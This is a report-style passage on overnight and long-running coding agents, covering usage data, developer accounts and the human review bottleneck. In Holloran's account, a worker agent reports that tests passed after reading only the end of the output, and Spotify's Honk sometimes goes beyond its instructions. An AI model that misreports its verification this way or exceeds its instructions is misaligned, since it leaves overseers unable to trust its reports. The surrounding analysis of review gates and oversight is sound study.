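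In Jellyfish's data, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, against 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Jellyfish defines low supervision as human involvement for no more than 30% of the turn. A 94-minute turn could therefore include up to 28 minutes of involvement, which is substantial, and still count as low supervision. The share of time a person is involved also tends to fall as turns get longer, because a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but less than 1% of a two-hour one. Someone who reads along without typing would apparently count as uninvolved.

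The old measure of automatic approval will be harder to use from now on, because since 14 August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on most plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. A session without manual approval used to reflect a user's decision, but now the user may just have kept the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well people oversee the actions of agents on the company's own systems.

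### Do longer runs get more done?

In Jellyfish's data, agent turns above the 99.9th percentile in length averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of changes) and 0.178 merged pull requests, compared with 0.020 commits and 0.016 merged pull requests for turns below the 90th percentile. Jellyfish Research concludes that long-running agents are more productive.

The comparison ignores how long the turns lasted. Half of all turns lasted a minute or less and 95% lasted no more than eight minutes, so those below the 90th percentile averaged about four minutes at most. 100 hours of these short turns would therefore yield at least 23 merged pull requests. The longest turns lasted at least 94 minutes each, so 100 hours of them would yield at most 11. If the turns Jellyfish could link to GitHub were about as long as the rest, short turns produced at least twice as many merged pull requests per hour.

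That doesn't make short turns better either. An hour of agent time at night may take none of the developer's attention, so a slow run can still be worthwhile. Long turns may also produce more because developers save large, well-specified jobs for them, and some of the output credited to a long turn may depend on several short planning turns before it. A fair comparison would give similar tasks to long and short runs, then count the useful results and the time the developer spent preparing and checking them.

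Lines of code are an even weaker measure. Among the long turns, those with low supervision added about 11,800 net lines each, roughly 11 times as many as closely supervised ones. Jellyfish treats this as a possible sign of productivity in its half-year report, but its original study was more cautious, noting that people might step in because the agent was going wrong or because the task needed less code. According to Cursor's figures, the top 1% of its users generate 30,000 to 40,000 lines a week, about as much as 45 median developers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* asks whether these users also produce 45 times as many bugs, and how much business value the software adds.

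Long turns also contain a lot of waiting. In a small sample, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for CI to finish, which may have been what the developer wanted. Another woke every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output. Work on websites and data pipelines seemed to involve long waits for tests and other jobs, while work on logins and permissions had the least idle time. Jellyfish inferred these reasons from the text of commits and pull requests, so they are educated guesses.

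### Scheduled work and weekends

OpenAI and Anthropic both undercount unattended work by an unknown amount. OpenAI's totals exclude turns started by a batch script, and Anthropic's durations cover only interactive sessions, so a Ralph loop would probably be missing from both. Anthropic says in its June follow-up that the non-interactive use it excluded is "a substantial share of activity". OpenAI also removes any gap of more than 30 minutes between an agent's responses, because the agent is often waiting for a person. This is reasonable for an abandoned chat, but it would also remove a two-hour test run.

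Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, about half of them in software engineering. It used a classifier, which classified 73% of the actions as having some human involvement. Anthropic found that some of these classifications were wrong, so at least a quarter of the actions probably had no human involvement. At the median company in Jellyfish's data, autonomous agents open only about 2% of pull requests. At the 90th percentile of companies, their share rose from 10% in January 2026 to 35% in April, about the level that Cursor had reported for its own cloud agents.

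Many jobs handed to cloud agents seem to need a person to come back and give further instructions. In June 2026, about a third of single-turn conversations with Cursor's cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns.

Public pull requests are another way to look for continuous work, because they appear on GitHub no matter how the agent's run began. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* counts those that carry an agent's mark. From 11 May to 31 October 2026, the average daily number was only 2.3% lower at weekends than on weekdays.

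| Agent | PRs per weekday | PRs per weekend day | Difference |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Code | 93,703 | 94,576 | +0.9% |
| Codex | 28,566 | 26,485 | -7.3% |
| Cursor agents | 10,674 | 9,541 | -10.6% |
| Jules | 5,043 | 4,936 | -2.1% |
| Copilot agent | 2,687 | 2,096 | -22% |
| Devin | 1,357 | 1,190 | -12.3% |

Amplifying concludes that coding agents are "mostly a workday tool", but such a small weekend drop is weak support for that. Excluding Claude Code, which accounts for about two thirds of the total, the drop is larger, at about 8%. Copilot's 22% drop may reflect its use by companies whose staff take weekends off.

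These counts come from a snapshot with data to 31 October, and the index has changed since. In Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), with data to 1 December, Jules falls from about 27,000 pull requests a week to nine, and the Copilot agent from about 13,000 to 170. Such sudden drops look more like a measurement fault than a real decline, though the report treats Copilot's as real. The index also misses private repositories and work agents do under a developer's own name, including most local Codex work. Its numbers for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex are estimates.

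High weekend activity also doesn't prove that agents are working alone. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Code users do less backend design and API debugging at weekends and more work on projects such as AI agents, which suggests that some switch from their jobs to hobbies. Amplifying's daily totals would be the same whether an agent opened a pull request on a schedule or its owner was at the keyboard.

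## What do developers who leave agents running report?

Usage data show how long agents ran, but not what they did overnight or whether anyone kept the result. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from developers describing their own set-ups. The most detailed accounts come from developers who are pleased with their set-ups, but even they write at length about slow tests, wrong reports and programs that failed without an error message.

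### Five runs a day on a Mac mini

In *Turning a Base M4 Mac Mini Into an Always-On Automation Box*, the web developer Dan Holloran describes running scheduled agent tasks on a MacBook Air. The tasks stopped when he closed the lid and failed on hotel Wi-Fi, so he bought a Mac mini that could stay on.

Since June 2026 the Mac mini has started a Claude Code session five times a day, the first at 1:05 a.m. and the last at 9:05 p.m. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, lists his blog, a few small sites, three web apps with databases, a command-line tool, a metrics dashboard and a collection of shared packages. (In an announcement two days earlier he counted nine repositories.) Each session is an orchestrator, which looks for work in a fixed order:

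1. Repair any repository whose main branch is failing its tests.
2. Fix open pull requests that fail CI.
3. Respond to Holloran's review comments.
4. Work through open issues, highest priority first.
5. Turn follow-up ideas from earlier pull requests into new issues.

Repairs therefore come before new features, and the fifth step gives later runs something to do even if Holloran has filed nothing.

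For each task, the orchestrator starts a worker, which makes a fresh copy of the repository and writes the code. The orchestrator runs on Anthropic's Opus model and the workers on Sonnet. Before a worker can open a pull request, it must run the repository's checks and send its changes to a separate Opus process for review. The reviewer sees the changed lines but none of the worker's reasoning, because Holloran finds that a model tends to approve its own code when it reviews it in the same conversation. The worker fixes any issues and resubmits until the reviewer replies "No issues found".

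Only Holloran merges pull requests. The workers use a separate GitHub account that cannot approve or merge anything. He receives a review request only after every CI check has passed. When a decision is his to make, the orchestrator adds a question to a numbered list in a file instead of guessing. Every pull request also has a comment listing the checks, the number of review rounds, and any findings the worker skipped and why. Holloran reads the skipped findings first.

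In one November run, the agents opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 of them within a few hours. Over three hours, that would be one about every five and a half minutes. Many may have been routine, since the agents' duties include library updates, but he doesn't give their size or say whether any caused trouble later. This was one of about 750 runs, if the machine kept to its schedule for five months, and he gives no total for the whole period.

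Holloran considers the agents' notes more useful than their volume of work. When something breaks in an interesting way, the orchestrator records what happened, why, and how to apply the lesson next time. There are now 98 notes, some of which correct earlier mistaken ones. A mistaken note can do more harm than a forgotten one, because later sessions may act on it.

### What Holloran got wrong

Holloran planned nine articles about the project and had published two by 5 December 2026. The second, *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (2026), describes two workers that separately reorganised the same kind of CI configuration on the same day. Both reported that the tests passed, but both pull requests failed CI within minutes because some tests checked the names of the CI jobs, which the workers had changed. When Holloran asked the first worker how it had verified the tests, it replied that it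 had read only the end of the output.

In most of the other cases, the workers reported their results correctly but had run the wrong checks. Holloran found five causes:

- CI ran a stricter code-quality check than the one the workers used. In one run, this failed two of seven pull requests.
- CI checked data types in the test files, which neither the tests nor the ordinary quality check did.
- A reference to another file worked during testing but broke when the app was built for production.
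- A fresh copy of a repository needed a set-up command before its tests could run, and several workers lost time rediscovering this.
- CI used a newer version of Node, the software that runs the code. All 3,933 tests passed on the Mac mini, but the newer version was fast enough to expose a timing fault that lasted less than a millisecond.

Holloran now has workers run exactly the commands that CI runs and paste the test program's summary line into their reports. He more or less concedes that a model could still make up the line, but he can compare it with the CI log in five seconds. A correct result can also become outdated. One pull request passed at 3:13 a.m. and failed at 3:20 with no change to the code, because someone had published a security warning about one of its libraries in between.

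Signals about whether a run had succeeded could also be wrong. In *The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source* (2026), Holloran explains that Claude Code, when run from a script, stops background workers after ten minutes by default. His workers needed much longer, so Claude Code stopped them before they could open a pull request, yet still exited with the code for success. He raised the limit to 90 minutes and now searches the log for the relevant message. His check for failed logins once flagged a healthy run because the agent had printed the script, which included the error message the check was looking for.

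His most serious admission is that for months he stayed logged in to GitHub on the Mac mini under his own account, the one that can approve and merge. Every worker runs as the same user on that computer, so an attacker who took control of one could have used his login to bypass the merge gate. He doesn't report that anyone did. The last article in the series will cover this mistake, and other articles will cover two false rules the agent learned about unreliable tests, notes that went out of date, and his former practice of letting every pull request try to repair a broken main branch.

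### Where one night went

Juraj Blahunka had Claude Code agents build 11 features for his iPhone notes app in a single 14.6-hour run, then had another agent work out how every second was spent. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (2026), he describes a manager session that wrote no code and took the features one at a time. For each one, a new agent wrote a plan, built the feature, and added tests and a screen recording as proof that it worked. Two reviewers, one running Claude Opus and the other GPT, then checked the change. The agent fixed what they found and proved again that the feature worked, and the manager merged it. Unlike Holloran's agents, which have to wait for him at the merge, Blahunka's could go on to the next feature.

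The analysis agent read the transcripts and the version history and assigned each second to one category. When two activities overlapped, it counted only the more expensive one. It estimated that about 10% of the time might be misclassified, mostly between the first two rows of the table, so their combined total is more reliable than either figure alone.

| Activity | Minutes | Share of the night |
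| :- | -: | -: |
| Tests that operate the app on a simulated phone | 292 | 33% |
| Other checks on the simulated phone, including video | 287 | 33% |
| Model thinking and writing | 227 | 26% |
| Waiting for code review | 47 | 5% |
| Tests of small pieces of code | 13 | 1% |
| The manager | 9 | 1% |
| Builds | 8 | 1% |

A model that took no time would have saved only the 227 minutes in the third row. The remaining 74% of the night would still have taken about 10.8 hours, making the run about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Removing all the time spent on the simulated phone would have made the run nearly three times as fast.

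The 1.35 limit assumes that the faster model would take the same steps. A more accurate model could reduce the time spent testing, because mistakes caused much of it. Fixing problems after the reviews took 289 minutes, a third of the night, and most of that time went to more work on the simulated phone. The agents also recorded about 73 takes to produce 11 videos, starting again when a frame looked wrong.

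Blahunka had already tried to speed up the tests. The first of the 11 features replaced 45 tests with 12 longer journeys through the app, which cut the time for the full set from 875 seconds to 375. But the agents then ran the full set 20 times and smaller groups of tests 191 times. Speeding up animations seemed to save 2.1%, but the Opus reviewer showed that two identical runs could differ by about 7%. Running the tests on three simulated phones at once cut the time to 274 seconds but made one test fail, so he went back to one phone.

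The reviewers found 127 problems. About 36 were real bugs, or more than three per feature, in code that the agents had already tested and filmed. Another 56 were minor style issues, and the agents reproduced, fixed and retested each one separately. Blahunka concludes that the reviews were worth the time, and that the main drawback was having to prove again that each feature worked.

He also concludes that one feature was too large. It bundled eight small additions and took 241 minutes, 28% of the night. Each addition averaged about 30 minutes, while the other ten features averaged about an hour each, so his figures don't show that splitting the feature would have saved time.

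After the analysis, Blahunka made six changes:

- Two agents work on different features at once, each with its own worktree and simulated phone.
- Reviews start as soon as the agent saves its change, while the tests are still running.
- Each feature gets one video, recorded around a test that stays in the codebase.
- The full set of tests runs once per feature, at the end.
- The agent builds the app afresh before every test run, because one agent had wasted two recordings on an old version.
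- Small points of style wait for a final clean-up.

The next run produced twice as many features. Blahunka's analysis had predicted that running two agents at once would be enough to double the output. It had also predicted a saving of 30 to 40 minutes on the average feature, which took 80 minutes. Together, those estimates imply at least three times as many features. The second run may have had harder features, or the savings may have been smaller than expected, but two nights are too few to tell.

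Other measurements divide the time differently. The LessWrong post *Your agents are not time aware* timed two coding agents on the same programming tasks and found that over 80% of the time went on thinking and writing rather than waiting for tools. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 took 17.5. The company Eachlabs expected CI and review to slow its agents down, but found that 92.5% of the time went on local work and only 7.5% on waiting for remote systems. Its "local work" includes testing, however, so most of Blahunka's night would also count as local work. An agent that has to tap through an iPhone app will probably spend longer on checks than one whose tests finish in seconds. Jellyfish's examples of agents waiting hours for CI fit this pattern.

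### Handing over the work step by step

Few people start by leaving an agent running overnight. In *Automating Myself Out of Development* (2026), Nune Isabekyan describes how she gradually removed herself from the work, starting with ordinary Claude Code sessions on her own computer. She enjoyed discussing ideas with the agent and left it what she called the boring parts. While she waited, she opened more terminal windows and started more features.

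She could pay proper attention to only two or three features at a time. With more, she mindlessly approved whatever the agents proposed. She also had to keep pressing Enter while they worked because she didn't trust them to proceed alone. A colleague persuaded her to try taking herself "out of the equation."

Isabekyan first moved one project to a rented Amazon server, so that an agent with full permissions could damage only that project. The move slowed her down because her instruction files had mixed up information from different repositories, and the agent seemed "stupid" again without its earlier conversations. She still worried about leaked passwords and keys, but she no longer had to watch the agent carry out a plan they had already agreed on.

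Next she tried supervising the server from her phone. It worked, but she soon gave it up because she didn't want to work when she was away from her computer, even just to glance at a chat. Unlike the developers in airports with half-open laptops, she wanted the agent to run on a schedule without sending her questions all evening.

Barret Blake kept more of the work for himself. For a month he had agents do the day-to-day development of DungeonHost, a side project he had already built several times, and he read every change before accepting it. In *What I Learned Letting AI Agents Run My Side Project*, Blake (2026) is most positive about the agents' work on chores such as updating libraries, renaming things consistently and writing tests. The agents also redesigned the interface, since he doesn't consider design one of his strengths, and explained old code he had forgotten.

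The agents had more trouble with unusual situations, such as time zones, empty screens or a network that dropped out halfway through a task. The code looked right and passed tests that the agent had written. Far fewer bugs reached Blake after he had Claude and Codex review each other's work. The agents also kept adding helpers and settings, each reasonable on its own, until he began writing "keep this as small as possible" in nearly every task. When he described a task in one lazy line, he got a plausible solution to a slightly different problem.

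In just over a month, the project had all but one of the old version's main features, along with many new ones. Blake admits that he measured nothing and is relying on intuition. He also had the advantage, which most new projects lack, of having spent years learning what the software should do.

### Five years of work in two weeks

Asana's test migration is the most widely publicised of these stories. Its four agents removed Enzyme, an old library for testing web interfaces. In *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026), Asana's engineering team says it gave each Codex agent its own folder and a five-sentence prompt containing the goal, the command for running tests, and an instruction to start with the easy files. The job took about a week and a half of engineering time.

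The engineers also tried tracked tickets, a running notes file, subagents and a more detailed prompt, and almost all of these additions made the results worse. Choi's 25-hour run at OpenAI relied on notes files, but his agent was building a new product and had many decisions to remember. At Asana, an agent could find the remaining work by searching for files that still used Enzyme, and the codebase already contained good examples to copy.

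The agents also followed Asana's outdated documents, some of which still recommended Enzyme. The engineers had to step in most often because of slow or unreliable tools, including a code check that sometimes took more than ten minutes and local checks that disagreed with CI, the same mismatch that misled Holloran's workers.

Asana discloses that its article is part of a partnership with OpenAI, which published its own version as *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026). The headline compares two weeks of actual work with an estimate. Dan Ubilla, who leads Asana's developer productivity group, told Gergely Orosz in *We need to talk about migrations with AI* that five years was how long the company expected the migration to take if it stayed a low priority. No team would have worked on it continuously for those five years, and engineers had already converted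 about a quarter of the roughly 4,000 files.

The company also estimated that the work would have cost $6 million by hand, compared with about $12,000 for the agents' models and infrastructure. Engineers guessed generously how long one file would take, multiplied that by the 3,000 or more files that remained, and added some related work. Orosz thinks the result is probably too high, because people get faster with practice. He says OpenAI's arithmetic assumed $300,000 a year per engineer, so $6 million would pay for 20 years of one engineer's work. Airbnb, which used AI for a similar migration in 2025, estimated that converting about 3,500 files by hand would take only a year and a half.

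Asana still saved a lot of time. At Airbnb's estimated rate, 3,000 files would take one engineer about 15 months, roughly forty times the week and a half that Asana reports. Other migrations like this have also been slow. HubSpot took two and a half years to move more than 76,000 tests off Enzyme with almost no automation, while its teams continued to release new features. Asana's reported time is believable, but the task suited agents unusually well because it consisted of thousands of similar pieces and a tool could check each one.

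### People who stopped or cut back

Dex Horthy founded HumanLayer, which sells software for working with coding agents. For three or four months, his team let agents build a system with little supervision and left doubtful code in place to see whether the agents could recover. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, the system grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines. It included an "insanely complicated state machine", with four processes passing messages to each other in several ways. HumanLayer eventually archived the whole codebase.

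Horthy's explanation is that agents imitate the code they find, so they repeat one poor decision in later code. Asana's engineers saw agents copy both good and awkward patterns, though on a smaller scale. The conference organiser AI Engineer recounts that in July 2025 HumanLayer let agents write code that nobody read. When the agents hit a problem they couldn't solve, Horthy had to investigate a codebase he no longer knew, and he brought code review back.

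If both accounts describe the same trial, it used models that are now more than a year old. The team also made failure more likely by leaving bad code in place. Horthy has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because HumanLayer's product is meant to keep engineers in control of what agents build, and the foundation's article promotes his conference talk. But few companies publicise a codebase they had to abandon, and Horthy still uses agents and thinks they write individual features very well.

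Pawel Jozefiak also cut back, but because checking the agents' work wore him out. For three or four months he ran agents on many projects at once, with more than 50 threads open on some days. In *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First* (2026), he writes that he loved it and got more done than ever. The agents did the middle of each job, and he tested and approved the result. A single check was easy, but 50 a day left him exhausted by the end of the week. He is now rebuilding his work around the decisions that only he can make. He had no complaint about the agents' code, so better models might make his problem worse by giving him more results to check.

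Steve Yegge still has agents work all night, now on a video game he began in 1996, but he has abandoned Gas Town, the orchestrator he built for himself and others to use. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (2026), he admits that he only ever used Gas Town to build itself. It worked well until Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which kept finding "just two more things" to change in Gas Town and never got round to other work. Yegge also gave up on the idea of reusable harnesses and wrote one just for himself. His experience suggests that a set-up tuned to one model can fail when the next arrives, which is a reason to doubt advice from anyone who has used only one version.

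SoluTerminal's *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (2026) describes a team that scaled back less. The team runs many agents and had built a workflow engine to coordinate them, but later deleted it. It also at first wrongly blamed a slowdown on its hardware. Agents used to ask another agent for a share of the machine's capacity. Now they use a lock, which lets one program at a time use a resource. The team had not yet measured the new arrangement.

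### Prompts, gates and missing failures

Clever wording may matter little, but someone still has to write down what the agents should do and how to tell when it is done. Asana could keep its prompt to five sentences because existing code and tests already supplied most of that. Blake found that the quality of the result followed the quality of his task description almost perfectly. Holloran calls prompts "the easy part" and advises anyone building a similar system to start with the plumbing and the gates, but his own orchestrator's instruction file is 544 lines of English, including the task order, retry limits and review rules. He stops a formatting tool from tidying the file because a change in layout could alter the instructions that workers receive.

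The accounts agree more clearly about checking. Holloran, Blahunka and Blake all have a second model review the first one's work and found it worthwhile. Most also have a person approve merges. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes an overnight system that sorts bug reports, plans fixes and writes them, but leaves every merge to a human. Among the set-ups described in detail here, only Blahunka's merged code on its own during the night, and he was working on his own app, where nobody else had to deal with the result.

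Agents seem to do best on well-defined tasks whose results can be checked quickly. Examples include Blake's chores, Asana's test files and Airbnb's migration, in which a simple loop converted 75% of the files in four hours. The next 22% took a more elaborate system and four more days, and engineers spent a week finishing the last 3%. But people tend to choose such tasks for their agents, so the accounts are little evidence of how the same set-ups would handle a vague or unfamiliar job.

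Developers choose whether to write about their agents, and those with a good story have more reason to, because it gains them readers or customers. Someone whose overnight runs produced nothing useful may just stop them without writing about it. The published accounts rarely include the hours spent building the system or the number of faults found after merging. None of the accounts here compares the agents' work with the same tasks done by hand.

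Even an honest developer may not know that an agent's work is faulty. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), the software trainer Jason Gorman accepts that some people sincerely believe their agents work reliably for days. He writes that in the cases where he has been fairly sure nobody intervened, the work was unreliable and its owner hadn't noticed. He recommends mutation testing, in which a tool introduces small faults into the code to see whether the tests catch them. If they don't, the same tests could miss real faults. Gorman earns his living teaching careful programming, and he doesn't say how many projects he has examined. But Blahunka's overnight run shows how a developer could miss faults. Without the two reviewers, he would have had 11 features, passing tests and a video of each feature working, with no sign of the 36 or so bugs.

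## Who checks the code that arrives overnight?

Suppose a developer wakes up to 36 new pull requests, as many as Holloran's agents opened in one run. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take six hours. A developer with two hours a day for review would get through 12, and the agents would add another 36 that night. After five such days, 120 pull requests would be waiting, and clearing them would take ten more days even if the agents stopped. With a third hour of review each day, the backlog would still grow, by 18 pull requests a day instead of 24.

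Two hours a day is a realistic allowance for code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, in which the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Ten minutes may be too short for each review, since Cursor reports that the median size of its users' pull requests has more than doubled since January.

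After engineers at the software company Assembled adopted coding agents, they opened more pull requests but merged only slightly more. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16, and that it was becoming normal for one engineer to have dozens of pull requests waiting. Reviews may also take longer. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

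A team in this position can have its agents produce less, read less of what they produce, or automate more of the checking.

### Producing less and reading less

Teams could limit output with a rule that agents start nothing new while ten pull requests are waiting. That prevents a backlog, but it gives up some of the output that people run agents overnight to get. Newman and colleagues recommend a milder measure: requiring authors to work through an AI review before they submit a change, so that fewer half-finished changes reach a colleague. Developers in the study rated moving work from reviewers to authors and tools among the most helpful strategies, along with better support from employers for reviewing.

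Reviewers may start reading less without deciding to. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public repositories during 2025. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviewing to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. In the same repositories, approval of human-written pull requests fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient generally.

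Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, with people inspecting code less after many uneventful approvals and as their workload grows. But the agents also received updates that year, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed. The study didn't measure how long people spent reading or how many faults got through, either of which would have helped settle the question.

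### How Spotify checks its agent's work

Spotify has described its automated checks in unusual detail. Long before it used agents, Spotify had a system called Fleet Management that ran scripts to make the same change, such as updating a library, across thousands of software components. One script grew to over 20,000 lines to handle special cases, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later*. In February 2025 the company began testing whether an agent with written instructions could replace the scripts for harder changes. This agent, Honk, works in the background and sends pull requests to the teams that own the code.

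Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes three ways the company's agent, Honk, can fail. If Honk produces no pull request, someone may have to make the change by hand. If the pull request fails CI, an engineer has to decide whether to fix the half-broken code. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes CI but does the wrong thing, because such errors are hard to spot among thousands of changes.

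Ordinary programs check the code first. Honk can use a tool to verify its work, but it isn't told what the tool runs. If a component contains a build file for Maven, which builds Java programs, the tool runs the Maven checks automatically. It returns only the most relevant errors to save space in the context window. All the relevant checks run again before Honk opens a pull request, and if any check fails, the pull request isn't opened. These checks catch code that fails to build or fails its tests, but they can miss a wrong change in a component with few tests.

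A second model then judged the proposed change, seeing only the change and the original instructions. Over thousands of sessions it rejected about a quarter of the changes, most often because Honk had gone beyond the instructions. Honk corrected itself after about half of these rejections, so roughly one session in eight ended with a rejected change.

By March 2026 Spotify had removed the judge. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers, the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes, and as models improved, verification steps in Honk's own instructions were enough. It is unclear how many valid changes the judge blocked, because Spotify hadn't formally evaluated it.

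The judge had a narrower job than Holloran's and Blahunka's second models. It checked whether a change matched the request, while they look for bugs. Other companies are adding reviewers of the broader kind. The makers of Todoist, a to-do app, built one called Doistbot to complement human review. *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2* (Prasad, 2026) reports that Doistbot runs about 4,500 reviews a month at an average cost below $2 each. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, in late November. A team can now get its coding agent and its review agent from the same company.

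A reviewing model can err by accepting a wrong change or rejecting a correct one. *More Effort or a Different Model?* calls the first a false success and the second a false alarm. Making the reviewer stricter may reduce false successes but cause more false alarms, which was Spotify's complaint about its judge.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. Developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI review, so the finding doesn't prove that AI review fails to help. But it gives little reason to expect that an AI reviewer will be enough to clear a backlog.

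### Deciding what a person must read

An AI review saves little human time if a person still has to approve every change, so some companies sort changes by risk and let the safest ones merge automatically. *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web hosting company Vercel, distinguishes agreeing on what to build from confirming that it works. Vercel argues that most changes in a mature codebase need only the confirmation, and that AI handles this well. It says that requiring human approval for every documentation update or small styling change slows engineers down without making the code safer.

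Assembled also built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk pull requests. Merged pull requests then rose to 2.4 times their level before agents. Throughput for large pull requests rose 3.5-fold, although the automated reviewer generally didn't approve those. People may have had more time for them with fewer small ones to review. Wang calls the results early, and merge counts don't show whether more faults got through.

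Sorting by risk works only if the rules are accurate, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A one-line edit to a settings file is more likely to take down a service than a 500-line change to the documentation.

By March 2026, teams at Spotify were merging 1,000 of Honk's pull requests every ten days. Six months earlier, merging that many had taken three months. The speakers InfoQ reported on said review had become the bottleneck. Their response included letting the engineers who run a migration approve their own pull requests, closing stale pull requests, and possibly merging documentation changes automatically. Spotify also wants to make its codebase more uniform so that agents make fewer mistakes and their changes are easier to review.

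Automatic merging is harder to justify where tests are missing. A later instalment of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a migration in which Honk changed data pipelines whose repositories rarely had tests. Honk couldn't check its own work, so the teams that owned the pipelines had to test the changes by hand before merging 240 pull requests. Spotify estimates that it saved ten engineering weeks, but it gives the same estimate for doing the whole migration manually. It therefore doesn't seem to have subtracted the time the teams spent testing, or the work needed for a third group of pipelines that Honk didn't migrate.

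The volume has kept growing since then. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports 76% more pull requests to review, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that monthly merged changes have more than doubled. Over several years, Fleet Management has merged more than 2.5 million maintenance pull requests, the vast majority with no human involved. Honk can account for only a small part of these, so they mostly show that scripts can make simple changes safely.

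Even simple changes can go wrong. In 2026 an automated library upgrade passed Spotify's checks but failed in production and affected users. Singer doesn't say in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* whether a script or an agent made the change. Spotify is strengthening its safeguards, expanding its ability to undo changes, and scheduling automated changes during the owning team's working hours. An agent could still write the code overnight, but the change should arrive when someone is there to deal with a fault.

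### OpenAI's product without hand-written code

A team at OpenAI went further and made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and had Codex write everything in it. After five months, the repository held about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, and the team has since grown to seven engineers.

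Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and keeps revising until they approve it, without waiting for a colleague's approval. It then often merges the change itself. If a test fails unpredictably, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible on a team that produced changes slowly.

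The team merged about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. A million lines across 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and the true average is higher if the agents also rewrote or deleted code. Reading that much would have taken an engineer more than ten minutes per pull request, or more than 35 minutes a day.

The engineers gave Codex more ways to check its own work. Each change can have its own running copy of the product, which Codex operates through a browser while reading the logs. When it fixes a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the product working after the fix. A person can judge two short videos faster than hundreds of lines of code. But a video shows only the behaviour that the agent recorded, and Blahunka's agents recorded videos of features that turned out to have bugs.

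Other automatic checks protect the structure of the code. For example, each part of the product has fixed layers, and the checks reject code that depends on a layer in the wrong direction. Codex still copied poor patterns from existing code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Background agents now look for these patterns and open small pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these requests in under a minute.

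OpenAI's team could set strict rules from the start and put the information its agents needed into the repository, whereas an older codebase may have few tests and depend on knowledge nobody has written down. The team's product was also an internal trial version with some outside testers, so mistakes were relatively easy to correct. In a payment system, a bad merge could charge thousands of customers twice. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results will transfer without similar investment, and says the team doesn't know how well the structure will hold up over years.

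### What happens to agents' pull requests

Public repositories show how people respond to agents' work when they do review it. Many studies use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, according to *VeeReview* (2026). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used AIDev to find popular Python projects and collected 9,428 agent-written pull requests from 489 of them, up to November 2025. Projects merged about 85% of human-written pull requests. The table covers the 309 projects with at least two pull requests from the same agent.

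| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged | Estimate adjusted for project |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Codex | 5,954 | 91% | 73.5% |
| Devin | 1,346 | 38% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 1,218 | 70% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 521 | 55% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 191 | 79% | 84.3% |

Codex's unadjusted acceptance rate is higher than the human rate, but its adjusted rate is well below it, probably because many of its pull requests went to projects that accept nearly everything. Claude Code's estimate is close to the human rate, but it is based on only 191 pull requests, and its users may be unusually good at getting changes accepted. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison of pull requests by the same authors in the same projects, in which Claude Code's merged less often than human-written ones.

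A rejected pull request doesn't necessarily contain bad code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agent pull requests by hand. Of these, 38% were closed with no meaningful human attention, 31% had a problem with the pull request as a whole, such as being a duplicate, and only 22% had a problem in the code. In a separate sample of 353, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found visible technical failures, such as failing tests, in 35.7%. The share was 24% for Devin and 48% for Codex.

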